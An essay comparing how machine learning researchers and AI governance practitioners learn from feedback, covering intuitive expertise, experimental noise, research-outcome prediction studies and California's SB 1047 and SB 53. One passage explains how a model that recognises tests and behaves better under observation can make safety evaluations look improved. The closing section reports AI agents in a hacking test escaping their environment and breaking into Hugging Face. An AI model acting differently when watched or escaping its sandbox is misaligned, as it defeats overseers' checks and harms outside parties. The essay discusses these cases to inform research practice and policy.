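# How AI Governance Practitioners and Empirical Machine Learning Researchers Learn From Feedback

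## What experience must provide before intuition can be trusted

People who work on artificial intelligence differ greatly in how soon and how clearly they find out they were wrong. An empirical machine learning (ML) researcher learns about AI systems mainly by training, changing and testing them. A governance practitioner tries to shape rules or institutions for AI, as an adviser, official, legislative staffer, advocate or policy researcher. After some years, both have hunches about what will work, and other people have to decide how far to rely on those hunches. Psychologists have studied the same problem in firefighters, nurses, auditors and stock pickers since the mid-twentieth century, and they now largely agree on what kind of experience people need before their hunches deserve trust.

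### Two working weeks

Many ML researchers now hand their experiments to AI agents, programs that write and run code on their own. *Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research*, one researcher's account of working this way, describes a good day. The researcher writes an idea into a notes channel, settles on a concrete experiment and starts an agent, which runs the whole experiment on a cloud computer. A short while later, the researcher reads the agent's report. Several of these cycles run at the same time.

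Experiments gave quick feedback even before agents did the coding. Ethan Perez's *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, an earlier guide, recommends keeping most experiments under about sixteen hours, so that one can run overnight and the researcher can read the result in the morning and start the next by evening. At that pace, someone who begins on Monday has four results by Friday. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, an organisation that studies the capabilities and risks of AI systems, outlines nested feedback loops that take minutes for an agent writing code, hours for short experiments, and days to weeks for training runs, data from human participants and peer review. Even with these slower loops, the researcher knows by Friday whether several specific guesses were right. A week of results rarely shows whether the project was worth starting, which is a question of research taste, the judgment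 a researcher uses for open-ended choices.

Anna Nickelson, a roboticist, spent a year on the staff of Senator Ben Ray Luján through TechCongress, a fellowship that places technologists in Congress. In *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow*, she writes that the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing or a markup (a session at which members amend a bill) almost every week. Each one the senator planned to attend took two to five days of preparation. The team researched the topic and the witnesses, met constituents and interest groups, and reviewed the senator's own record. They then condensed this into a few pages, with questions a witness could answer within the senator's five minutes.

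By Friday a staffer in that position knows whether the senator used the questions, whether the witness answered them, and whether reporters noticed. One question that Nickelson helped write set off a storm on Twitter, and a bill she helped the senator cosponsor became a major story, which nobody in the office seems to have expected. But the staffer still doesn't know whether the hearing changed anything that a company or an agency does, or whether the bill would do any good as law, and may never find out about the bill. *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warns entrants that it can be hard to know whether a policy they helped enact was beneficial. A policy researcher may get even less feedback. Brundage writes in *FAQs and General Advice on AI Policy Careers* that before becoming a manager he led projects that typically took months and sometimes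 years. On most Fridays, then, nobody would have had a finished paper to react to.

A feedback loop is the cycle of making a judgment, seeing what follows, and adjusting the next judgment. Both people completed several loops that week, so governance work does provide some feedback, but they learned about different things. The researcher learned how models behave, which is what a researcher is trying to understand. The staffer learned about senators, witnesses and reporters, whose actions are early steps toward a policy's effects. What a week like this teaches depends on the person's learning environment, meaning what they see and how soon, how often and how accurately they see it.

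### Intuition as recognition

Intuition means a judgment that comes to mind without deliberate reasoning. Herbert Simon wrote in 1992 that it is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." In his account, a familiar pattern in the situation acts as a cue that gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), both accepted this definition. They had expected to disagree. Klein had spent much of his career studying experts whose intuition worked, such as fire commanders, who usually thought of a single option, imagined carrying it out, and changed it only if they imagined it failing. Kahneman had spent his career showing how often intuitive judgment goes wrong. Their agreement on the conditions, despite such different leanings, is a reason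 to take the conditions seriously.

In one example, nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how they knew. Researchers took them through specific incidents and identified a set of cues, some of them absent from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. So a colleague's inability to explain a hunch is only weak evidence against it.

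If intuition is recognition, there must be something to recognise, and the person must have had the chance to learn it. These are Kahneman and Klein's two conditions. They call the first validity, the degree to which observable cues are stably related to what happens next. A burning building probably gives early signs that it is about to collapse, but public information probably doesn't show where a share price will go next, because traders would already have acted on it. The second is prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. It can be missing even where the first holds, as when firefighters who know house fires well face a fire in a skyscraper whose steel has lost its heat shielding.

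In their view, long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. They rely on Philip Tetlock's long study of expert predictions, in which experienced specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers at forecasting distant political events. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, explain that weather forecasters do better because they predict something fairly predictable every day and learn the result within a day. When these forecasters gave a 90 percent chance of rain, it rained about 90 percent of the time, whereas in most studies people who are 90 percent sure of a prediction are right about 70 percent of the time.

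Someone who lacks practice or prompt feedback can sometimes arrange to get it, but neither will help if there is no pattern to learn.

### Confidence and luck

People's confidence in their intuition is a poor guide to whether it can be trusted. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and came away from each interview convinced that he knew how the candidate would do. Statistics from the training school then showed that his assessments had next to no predictive value. He still felt the same conviction after seeing these results, and he named it the illusion of validity.

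Kahneman and Klein argue that people feel sure when the information they hold fits together, whatever its quality, so thin, repetitive evidence can produce a very firm belief. If a practitioner hears the same account of a ministry from five people who all got it from one official, the account will feel solid even though it has only one source. Kahneman and Klein would judge a hunch, whether one's own or someone else's, by the environment it came from and the person's history of learning that environment.

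Luck makes a skill harder to learn but does not prevent learning. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity game, even though good players lose many hands, because what a player can observe is stably related to the odds. A skilled player finds favourable bets more often, and over enough hands the skill improves and shows in the player's results.

The slighter a person's skill, the more cases it takes to distinguish it from luck. Suppose someone's judgments are right 55 percent of the time, where guessing would be right half the time. Over *n* cases, luck alone typically moves a guesser's share of right answers by about 0.5/√*n*. The person's advantage of 0.05 is twice that size only when *n* reaches about 400. If the judgments are right 70 percent of the time, about 25 cases are enough. A poker player can play 400 hands in a few long evenings, but someone who makes four such judgments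 a year needs a century to establish the smaller advantage and about six years to establish the larger one. Until then, neither they nor their colleagues can easily tell skill from a run of luck, and Kahneman and Klein note that people who succeed by chance are prone to believe in their own skill.

### Good at one task, poor at the next

These conditions can hold for some of a profession's tasks and not for others. A 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau found real expertise in physicists, accountants, test pilots and livestock judges, among others, and poor performance in stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for real skill at some tasks of a profession and little or none at others, and they believe it is the rule. In their example, auditors are good with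 "hard" data such as accounts receivable but may do much less well with "soft" data such as indications of fraud. That example rests only on a personal communication from Shanteau, but a published study supports a similar split among weather forecasters, who predict temperature and rain better than they predict hail.

Fractionation does harm mainly when people cannot tell where their skill stops, and Kahneman thinks that many cannot. Finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts may know a great deal about a company, a patient or a conflict, and may get enough feedback on their short-term judgments to be justifiably confident in them. They are also confident in their long-term judgments, even though feedback on those is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". In Klein's experience, by contrast, weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists tended to refuse questions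 outside their competence. He and Kahneman attribute this to standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error.

The Senate office looks more like Kahneman's cases than Klein's. A staffer who has prepared fifty hearings may well have become good at telling which question will get a real answer from a chief executive. The same staffer will also have views on what a bill would do to the industry in five years, and will feel about as sure of them because the subject is the same, but the fifty hearings support only the first kind of judgment. An ML researcher runs a similar risk when moving from predicting the next experiment to predicting the field's next decade.

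### Where the lesson was learned and where it is used

Even prompt and plentiful feedback can teach the wrong thing. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) explains how by comparing the learning setting, where a person learns how one thing relates to another, with the target setting, where they use that knowledge. An environment is kind if the two settings match apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically.

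Robin Hogarth had coined "kind" and "wicked" more loosely in 2001, for feedback that is good or bad in almost any way, and some writers still call an environment wicked because its feedback comes late. The narrower sense is more useful here because it separates slow feedback from misleading feedback, and feedback that takes two years can still be accurate. A kind environment can also be hard to predict, and with enough random noise, predictions in it can be worse than in a mildly wicked one.

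Their running example is a personnel manager who uses a test to choose whom to hire and learns how good the test is by watching how the new staff perform. This learning can go wrong in several ways, three of which matter a good deal for governance work.

Experience can leave out relevant cases. The manager who hires only people who score above ten never sees how the others would have done, and so cannot tell whether the test is keeping out bad workers or good ones. Policy advisers have the same trouble with proposals they never made. In *The invisible side of AI governance*, a co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, reports a similar criticism from Gabriel Alfour of the advocacy group ControlAI. An adviser who counts how often official documents adopt the adviser's wording is counting wording that was already acceptable. The count doesn't show how a bolder text would have fared.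 Bad experiences can also stop people from seeing further cases. Hogarth and colleagues cite the "hot stove" effect, in which a manager abandons a new process after one bad result and so never finds out whether the result was a fluke.

The population can change. If the local university lowers its admission standards, the strongest candidates disappear from the applicant pool, but the manager, who has not heard, keeps expecting them. Something somewhat similar happened with opioid policy, which 80,000 Hours retells as a warning for AI. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018 that dealt mainly with prescriptions, the problem legislators had experience with. Deaths kept rising through 2022, in part because a different problem, illegally produced fentanyl, was by then driving the increase.

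Finally, a person's own action can produce the outcome that seems to confirm the judgment. If the manager gives the new hires excellent mentors and they do well, the test looks better than it is. In an extreme case, a physician in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century was famous for spotting typhoid before anyone else could. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands between patients, and he was infecting the people he predicted would develop the disease. His feedback was quick, frequent and clear, and every case made him more confident. A milder version could occur in policy work if an adviser told allies that a bill had no chance and it failed because they stopped working on it.

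More experience helps with random error, because errors in both directions cancel out. Hogarth and colleagues point out that more experience may not help when the cases people learn from differ systematically from the cases they later judge. They add that people tend to assume the two match, and that even someone who knows that cases are missing has no clear rule for correcting the estimate.

### Five questions to ask of a judgment

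"Kind" and "wicked" describe how a person learns, and a single field can contain both kinds of learning. Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked* takes this point from Hogarth's 2001 book, which uses emergency medicine as an example. Diseases have valid symptoms, but emergency physicians rarely see how a treatment turned out because patients go home or to another ward. "Is AI governance a wicked field?" and "Does this person have good policy judgment?" are therefore poor questions.

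A better procedure starts by splitting the job into separate judgments, each narrow enough to have an answer, such as "Will the committee's staff keep this clause in the next draft?" The next step is to ask the following five questions about each judgment. They are adapted from a checklist in Hogarth's book for auditing one's own intuitions.

1. How soon does the answer come? An overnight experiment gives one by morning and a hearing question within the week. A statute may take years, by which time the person has often changed jobs and forgotten what they predicted.
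2. How many cases a year are there? This can vary enormously within one job title. Halfway through her fellowship, Nickelson met a fellow who was excited about their committee's first markup of the year. Hers was on its twelfth.
3. How noisy is the answer? Noise and the number of cases belong together, as the poker arithmetic shows: 25 cases are plenty for a strong pattern and useless for a faint one.
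4. Can the person trace the answer to the judgment? If a researcher changes one line of code and holds everything else fixed, a different score is probably due to that line. If forty organisations asked for the same clause, its appearance in a law tells each of them very little about its own advice.
5. Do past cases resemble future ones? Here one looks for the mismatches in the hiring example: cases the person never saw, a population that has since changed, and outcomes that the person's own action helped to produce.

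Some bad answers to these questions are more serious than others. A person can make up for slow feedback by writing predictions down at the time, and for noisy feedback by collecting more cases, perhaps including other people's. If the answer to either of the last two questions is no, more years of the same experience will mostly make the person more confident rather than more accurate. They may still have a good argument, but a colleague should judge it on its merits and give little extra weight to their years in the job.

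## What machine learning experiments teach, and what they do not

The easiest of an ML researcher's judgments to assess with the five questions is whether a change will raise the score. Results arrive overnight, so someone who starts an experiment on four evenings a week gets about 200 a year. A researcher who doubts a result can run the experiment again, so the amount of noise depends mostly on the budget. Successive experiments usually share code, data and scoring, so past cases resemble future ones.

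To learn from a failed experiment, a researcher has to know whether the idea was bad or just badly implemented. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the implementer matters when AI models do the work. Two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3, each implemented the same 66 ideas. For 58 of the ideas, the two results were within a quarter of the task's usual standard deviation of each other, and 25 pairs of scores were identical. In most of the other eight cases, either the idea was so vague that the models in effect ran different experiments, or one model cut its run short. So when a precisely described idea fails, the researcher can usually attribute the failure to the idea rather than the implementation.

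### A baseline, one change and a rerun

Quick results help researchers only if the experiment is set up so that they can interpret them. A score of 71 percent means little without a baseline, the score of a simpler method. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas from other researchers or from an AI model. One of the AI's ideas was an elaborate method called "Empathetic Cascading Networks". A reviewer gave the finished project a low overall score because the method did not clearly beat a basic prompt asking for empathy. Without that comparison, whoever ran the project could have concluded that the elaborate method was better.

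It also helps to change one thing at a time. If a researcher changes the training data and the learning rate together and the score rises by two points, the new data may have added three points and the new learning rate may have taken one away. The researcher will then think both changes helped and use the harmful learning rate again in the next project.

Scores also depend on luck. Training starts from random numbers and shuffles its examples, and a number called the seed fixes these random choices, so the same method gets different scores with different seeds. Suppose a new method beats an old one by 1 point, and each method's scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the researcher averages the scores from *n* seeds for each method, the variance of each average is 1/*n*. These variances add, so the standard error of the difference is √(2/*n*).

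| Seeds per method | Standard error of the difference | Chance that two equally good methods show a lead of 1 point or more for the new one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 points | 24% |
| 3 | 0.82 points | 11% |
| 8 | 0.50 points | 2% |

The last column assumes normally distributed noise. The same percentages apply when the new method is better. If it is better by 1 point, a single pair of runs will rank it below the old one 24 percent of the time. A researcher who runs one seed per method and believes the ranking will therefore be wrong in about one such comparison in four. Eight seeds per method mostly solve the problem, but that takes 16 runs. An effect half as large needs four times as many seeds for the same certainty, and small effects are common. Many of the ideas that Bansal and colleagues tested changed the score so little that even the direction of the change may have depended on how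 the data happened to be split.

Trying many things makes this worse. Suppose someone tries ten variants once each and none has any effect. With the same 1-point noise, the best of the ten will on average score about 1.5 points above its true level. Rerunning the winner takes little effort and usually makes the gain disappear, but people who are pleased with a result don't always do it.

Good experimenters seem to guard against this almost by habit. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 24 human experts with 20 AI models on eight research tasks. Participants only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, so coding skill mattered little. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest humans used their first experiment to measure how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run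 gain smaller than that variation. They usually changed one thing per experiment. Fable 5.1, one of the better models, rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.

Noise mattered even in these tasks, which had deliberately clean scoring. Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 of the experiments nine times each and found that even someone who knew an experiment's true average score would mispredict the score of a single run by about a fifth of the typical change from one experiment to the next.

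### Skills that take hours and skills that take months

Most of a researcher's other judgments take longer to test. In 2025, Neel Nanda, who has mentored many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models), sorted research skills by how long feedback takes. Researchers get feedback within minutes to hours on writing, running and debugging experiments, and on interpreting a single result. Feedback takes days for understanding the field's concepts or learning to explore without getting stuck. It takes weeks for deciding which experiment to run next, when to give up on a direction, and which ideas are too bad to try. It takes months for coming up with good ideas, which Nanda calls the core of research taste.

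Some slow skills are part of fast ones. Anyone can look at a plot within minutes of a run finishing. But noticing that the plot does not support the claim it appears to support is a slow skill on Nanda's list, because a researcher who misses the problem may not find out for a long time.

Here is how the five questions come out for three of the researcher's judgments. The numbers of cases are rough estimates.

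| Judgment | Wait for an answer | Cases a year | Noise | Traceable to the judgment? | Do past cases resemble future ones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will this change raise the score? | Overnight | About 200 | Low, with reruns | Yes | Usually |
| Should we drop this direction? | Weeks | 10 to 20 | Moderate | Partly, since nobody sees what the other choice would have led to | Within one topic |
| Is this idea worth a whole project? | Months | 2 to 4 | High | Partly, since execution and timing matter too | Less and less as the field changes |

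The bottom row is the main reason research taste develops slowly. In the last section's arithmetic, it took about 25 cases to tell someone who is right 70 percent of the time from someone who is guessing. A researcher who finishes three projects a year needs about eight years to collect that many. Each case is also hard to learn from, since a project can fail because the idea was bad, because the researcher gave up too early, or because another group got there first. And the researcher never finds out whether any of the ideas they dropped as unpromising were good.

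Nanda compares acquiring taste to training a neural network that starts out badly and gets very little data. The usual remedies are to learn more from each case, by writing down a prediction and reviewing what went wrong, and to borrow the judgment of a mentor who has seen more cases. Nanda tells newcomers to extend a published paper for their first projects rather than rely on their own taste.

Even experienced researchers find out late whether a research direction was a good bet. Nanda took part in a wave of research on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that a person can interpret. Thousands of experiments gave clear, accurate answers to small questions within hours or days, but they did not settle whether the whole line of work was worthwhile. That took much longer, and by 2025 Nanda had concluded that the technique was not the breakthrough it had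 once seemed.

In Nanda's experience, people become convinced by their own ideas well before they become good at choosing them, which fits what Kahneman and Klein found in other professions. A researcher's conviction may help them persist with a research direction, but it gives colleagues little evidence that the direction is good. Nanda has also found that it can help a beginner to pursue one or two exciting ideas and watch them fail.

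### How well researchers predict results

Part of taste is telling good ideas from bad ones before anyone tries them, and this can be measured. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from published papers and described each method without giving its results. The task was to pick the method that had scored better on more of the paper's benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare methods.

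They recruited 25 experts in natural language processing (NLP) to judge 45 pairs. Five experts were assigned to each of five topics, and about two-thirds of them had published on their topic. They spent about nine minutes on each pair. By majority vote, the experts picked the winner in 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9 percent), about the same as chance. The best expert on each topic, counted alone, brought the total to 27 pairs (60.0 percent). A version of GPT-4.1 that the team had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, and that could look up related papers, got 29 right (64.4 percent).

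This result supports only limited conclusions. With 45 pairs, the 95 percent interval around the experts' score runs from about 35 to 63 percent, so they may have had some skill. The model beat the best experts by only two pairs. The team also deliberately chose hard pairs. The same model scored 77 percent on the full test set of 1,585 pairs, and the experts would probably have done better there too. The experts were quickly judging summaries of other people's work, whereas a researcher choosing the next step in their own project knows the code, the data and what has already failed.

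The 60 percent for the best experts is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because the team picked those experts by their scores on the same pairs, with only about nine pairs per topic. If five people each judge nine pairs by flipping a coin, the luckiest gets 69 percent right on average. So the result gives no reason to think that a few of the experts were better at this than the others. The experts also did not seem to be seeing the same thing in the descriptions. An expert agreed with their group's majority vote 75 percent of the time, but coin-flippers would agree about 69 percent of the time, because each vote counts toward its own majority.

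The experts did share at least one weakness. In pairs where the more mathematically complex method lost, its complexity often misled them. This may be because reviewers reward sophisticated work, so researchers see a lot of it in print, but that is only a guess.

 Whatever the cause, a cue that experts trusted was pointing them the wrong way.

Larger datasets suggest that models can learn to predict which of two research ideas will perform better. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. A small model trained on most of these pairs picked the winner in 77.1 percent of the rest, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5 without such training. A model got credit only if it gave the right answer with the two ideas in both orders, so random guessing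 would have scored about 25 percent. Another version of the small model scored 67.5 percent on test pairs from Wen and colleagues.

On pairs from outside NLP, such as speech synthesis, however, the model that had scored 77.1 percent got 45.7 percent, about the same as GPT-5. This dataset included near-ties, which the main one left out, and that may explain some of the drop. The models' explanations also did not indicate how accurate they were. The version that did best on Wen and colleagues' pairs often justified its choice by calling one idea "more recent", although the descriptions had no dates. Mule and colleagues did not test human experts, so how people would do on these larger sets is unknown.

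In Kahneman and Klein's terms, the descriptions of research ideas contain valid cues, at least within one subfield, but researchers lack practice. The models learned from thousands of pairs with the answers attached, while a person who learns by carrying out projects gets a few answers a year.

The study by Si and colleagues shows how much work it takes to get those answers. Expert reviewers had already scored all 43 ideas as written proposals. Researchers then spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one, and a new group of reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing whether a person or an AI had proposed them. Carrying out the 43 ideas took about 4,400 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person.

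The scores before and after were only weakly correlated. For the 19 human-written ideas, the correlation was 0.16 between the two overall scores and 0.02 between expected and actual effectiveness. For the 24 AI ideas, the correlations were −0.09 and 0.17. These samples are too small to rule out a moderate relationship, and noise in review scores pushes any correlation toward zero. All of the ideas were about prompting language models, so the result may not apply to other kinds of research.

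On average, the human ideas scored 4.8 out of 10 for effectiveness both as proposals and as finished projects, while the AI ideas fell from 6.0 to 4.1. So the reviewers had a fair sense of how well a typical human idea would work, but they could not tell which particular ones would, and they badly overrated the AI's proposals. Si and colleagues' reading of the comments helps explain this. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work and rated how exciting that would be. They noticed missing baselines or high computing costs only when they saw the finished projects.

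The effects of small changes to an existing system are easier to predict. Bansal and colleagues gave AI models the current code, its score and a proposed change, and asked for the new score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82 percent of 269 ideas, and its predictions explained about half of the variance in the outcomes. That share was 94 percent when the task was to classify toxic comments but only 39 percent when it was to identify dog breeds. Half of the ideas were attempts to make the score worse, which probably made the direction easier to guess than in ordinary research. The study did not test people, but it shows that cues are available to someone who runs such experiments every day.

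People may also have some idea of which results they can predict. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predictions about experiments in the natural sciences, experts were right about 20 percent of the time overall, but 80 percent of the time on the questions they had rated most predictable and 5 percent of the time on those they had rated least predictable. If ML researchers are similar, it may be more useful to ask them whether anyone could predict a result than how sure they are of their own prediction.

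### Clear answers to the wrong question

More experiments help with the two problems discussed so far, too few results and too much noise, but not when the results differ systematically from what the researcher wants to know, as they do in a wicked environment.

Published papers are one source of such answers. Researchers read about far more experiments than they run, but most failures are missing from what they read. Suppose 20 groups try a method that does nothing, with three seeds each. Based on the table above, about two of them will see a gain of a point or more. If those two publish and the other 18 move on, a careful reader finds two independent successes and no failures. Nanda recommends papers as extra training for taste, and suggests guessing each result before reading it, but warns that papers are a biased sample. The same bias affects the models that learned from published pairs.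 Wen and colleagues did test their model on 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, and it got 21 right (63.6 percent), but that is a small sample.

Benchmarks can also mislead because they stand in for something harder to measure. One of the AI proposals in Si and colleagues' study was a prompting method meant to make a model's answers suit different cultures. Native speakers were supposed to rate the answers, but the researcher who carried out the proposal used a language model instead, to save time and money. A reviewer pointed out that nobody could tell whether the answers had become more culturally appropriate or had merely picked up features that language models rate highly. The experiment gave a quick, repeatable number, but someone who ran a hundred more like it would have become very good at getting high scores from the language model, without learning whether the answers suited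 each culture better.

Many research problems have no ready-made score, so researchers have to build their own. Jaffe and Sherburn imitated this on four of their tasks by hiding the score from two AI models. Both models made their own tests. The weaker one built its tests mostly from its own training data, and those tests often predicted the real score poorly. Hiding the score roughly halved how efficiently both models used their computing time, although with four tasks neither drop was statistically significant. The human experts did not try this version, so it is unclear how much efficiency they would have lost.

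A particular problem in safety research is that a model may detect that it is being tested. If it behaves better when it detects a test, a lower rate of bad behaviour in tests can mean that the model has become safer, or only that it has become better at detecting tests.

A made-up example shows how this could mislead researchers. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real situations of some kind, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20 percent of the tests, researchers will measure a rate of 8 percent. Now suppose a new training method leaves the model's real behaviour unchanged but raises the share of tests it recognises to 60 percent. The measured rate drops to 4 percent, and the researchers conclude that their method halved the problem. Repeating the experiment with more seeds would not reveal the mistake, because they would still measure about 4 percent.

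For someone deciding how far to trust an ML researcher's judgment, the gap between tests and real use matters more than noise in the results. A researcher who has spent years reducing measured misbehaviour has earned trust on how to do that. Whether their judgment also holds for models in use depends on how closely the tests resemble use, and running more of the same tests cannot settle that.

### Whether AI agents shorten the loop

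AI agents now do much of the work between having an idea and seeing a result. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published figures on this in September 2026. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the main figure, and *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it was measured. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into several hundred types. Claude then studied how people and AI had shared each type of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated each type on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The 26 percent figure is for August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and Claude did none of the work fully autonomously.

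That is a very fast change, even allowing for the fact that a model did the rating. But it measures who does the work, not how much sooner researchers find out whether they were right.

Google DeepMind's evidence bears more directly on speed, but it is mixed. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, quotes the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which lists DeepMind's thresholds for automating and for accelerating ML research as not reached. Yet The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (late November 2026) reports that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, calls AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. AI could help a good deal without reaching either threshold, but a lab chief's word in an interview is weak evidence of how much it helps.

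How much agents can do depends heavily on whether the task has a clear score. On TasteVal, which has one, Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing time of the best human expert to reach the same result. Even there, the models mostly tuned or combined known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model label 540 of the submissions, and it found none with a component new to the literature. The human experts produced nothing new in that sense either. Drawing on two case studies, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) similarly argues that agents can now make progress where success is easy to verify, but can't yet do open-ended research.

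So agents have shortened the already short feedback loops, and they are beginning to shorten some of the longer ones. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions, found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. A researcher who works this way spends less time debugging and more time on the judgments that used to get feedback only every few weeks. Agents are getting better at those judgments too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test at difficult points in real research sessions, in which Claude's choice of next step matched the human researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

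This could make research taste much quicker to acquire. An attempt at a TasteVal task by Opus 5.5 took at most five days and cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. A researcher could have agents try 25 ideas for about $7,000 and see all the results within a week. Trying them by hand, at three projects a year, would take about eight years.

But if all 25 results arrive together, the researcher has to choose the last idea before seeing how the first one went. Similarly, Jaffe and Sherburn say of computing power that a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while more machines only allow more experiments in each round. Testing many ideas quickly also works only when a score can settle each one in a few days. Whether a research direction mattered still depends on what other people manage to build on it, which takes as long as before.

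Agents also put a written report between the researcher and the data, and the report can be wrong. A researcher who reads only these reports gets more feedback than before but may not notice when some of it is inaccurate. Agents can also help with checking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, given the original code and data, AI systems went from reproducing about 20 percent of the published results in one benchmark in 2024 to nearly all of them fifteen months later. In 2025, Nanda advised researchers to reimplement the key experiments by hand before writing up a result that rests on AI-written code.

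## Why policy outcomes teach slowly

A policy adviser sees only one version of events, often years after giving the advice, and cannot rerun a legislative session the way an ML researcher can rerun an experiment with another seed when the result is ambiguous. The adviser therefore has to guess at the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the adviser had not acted. Attribution, or working out how much of a result was due to a given actor, depends on that guess.

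### From a memo to a harm avoided

Suppose an adviser writes a memo arguing that AI companies should have to report serious accidents to the government. The memo can prevent harm only after a legislative office grants a meeting, the meeting leads to a provision in a bill, the bill becomes law, an agency enforces it, companies change what they do, and the change works. The waits below are rough estimates.

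| Link | Wait for an answer | What else could have caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Memo to meeting | Days to weeks | The office was already talking to everyone with a view on the subject |
| Meeting to provision | Weeks to months | Other groups asked for the same thing, or staff copied another state's bill |
| Provision to law | Months to years | An election, a news event, or a governor who wanted it anyway |
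| Law to enforcement | A year or more | A scandal that forced the agency to act |
| Enforcement to company behaviour | Months to years | Customers, insurers, bad publicity, or the company's existing plans |
| Company behaviour to harm avoided | Years, often never | Luck, or other safeguards |

Practitioners get fewer chances to learn at each step toward a policy outcome. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that closed in 2025, held 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years. Congressional offices accepted its edits to draft bills three times. Its staff therefore had far more chances to learn how meetings go than to learn what gets a provision changed.

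For the memo to prevent harm, all six links must hold. If each has a 70 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the chance that all six hold is about 12 percent (0.7⁶). When an early link fails, the later ones go untested. For example, if the bill dies in committee, nobody finds out whether companies would have obeyed it.

The last link is hard to learn from even when everything goes well. Suppose a kind of disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening each year, and a new law either halves that risk or does nothing. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 60 percent if the law does nothing and 78 percent if it works. Someone who began evenly split between the two possibilities should, after ten such years, be only about 56 percent confident that the law works.

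### California's two bills

California's attempt to regulate the most capable AI models, or frontier models, shows how slowly these answers come. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the bill would have made companies building such models determine whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure. It also required annual outside audits and a kill switch. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

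That same month, Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on frontier models. Senator Scott Wiener then followed with a narrower bill, SB 53. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release of 9 July 2025, announced that new disclosure rules in the bill drew on the group's recommendations. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the advocacy organisations Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill. Anthropic supported it, and OpenAI, the Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed it.

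Legislators amended SB 53 on 5 September 2025, and the Assembly passed it 45 to 7 a week later. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and it gives more protection to employees who report violations. It omits the earlier requirements for audits and a kill switch. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that tech industry lobbying had weakened the bill.

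An advocate who started work on SB 1047 in February 2024 waited about twenty months to learn whether California would pass any frontier AI law. The law it passed, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and no one could begin to learn its results until then.

### What SB 53 had done by late 2026

The first possible test of the law came quickly. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it in releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune reported (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Six months later, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

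The committee held that hearing because of a much bigger event in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part. An official from the Office of Emergency Services testified that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report, though it looks like the kind of accident an incident-reporting law exists for.

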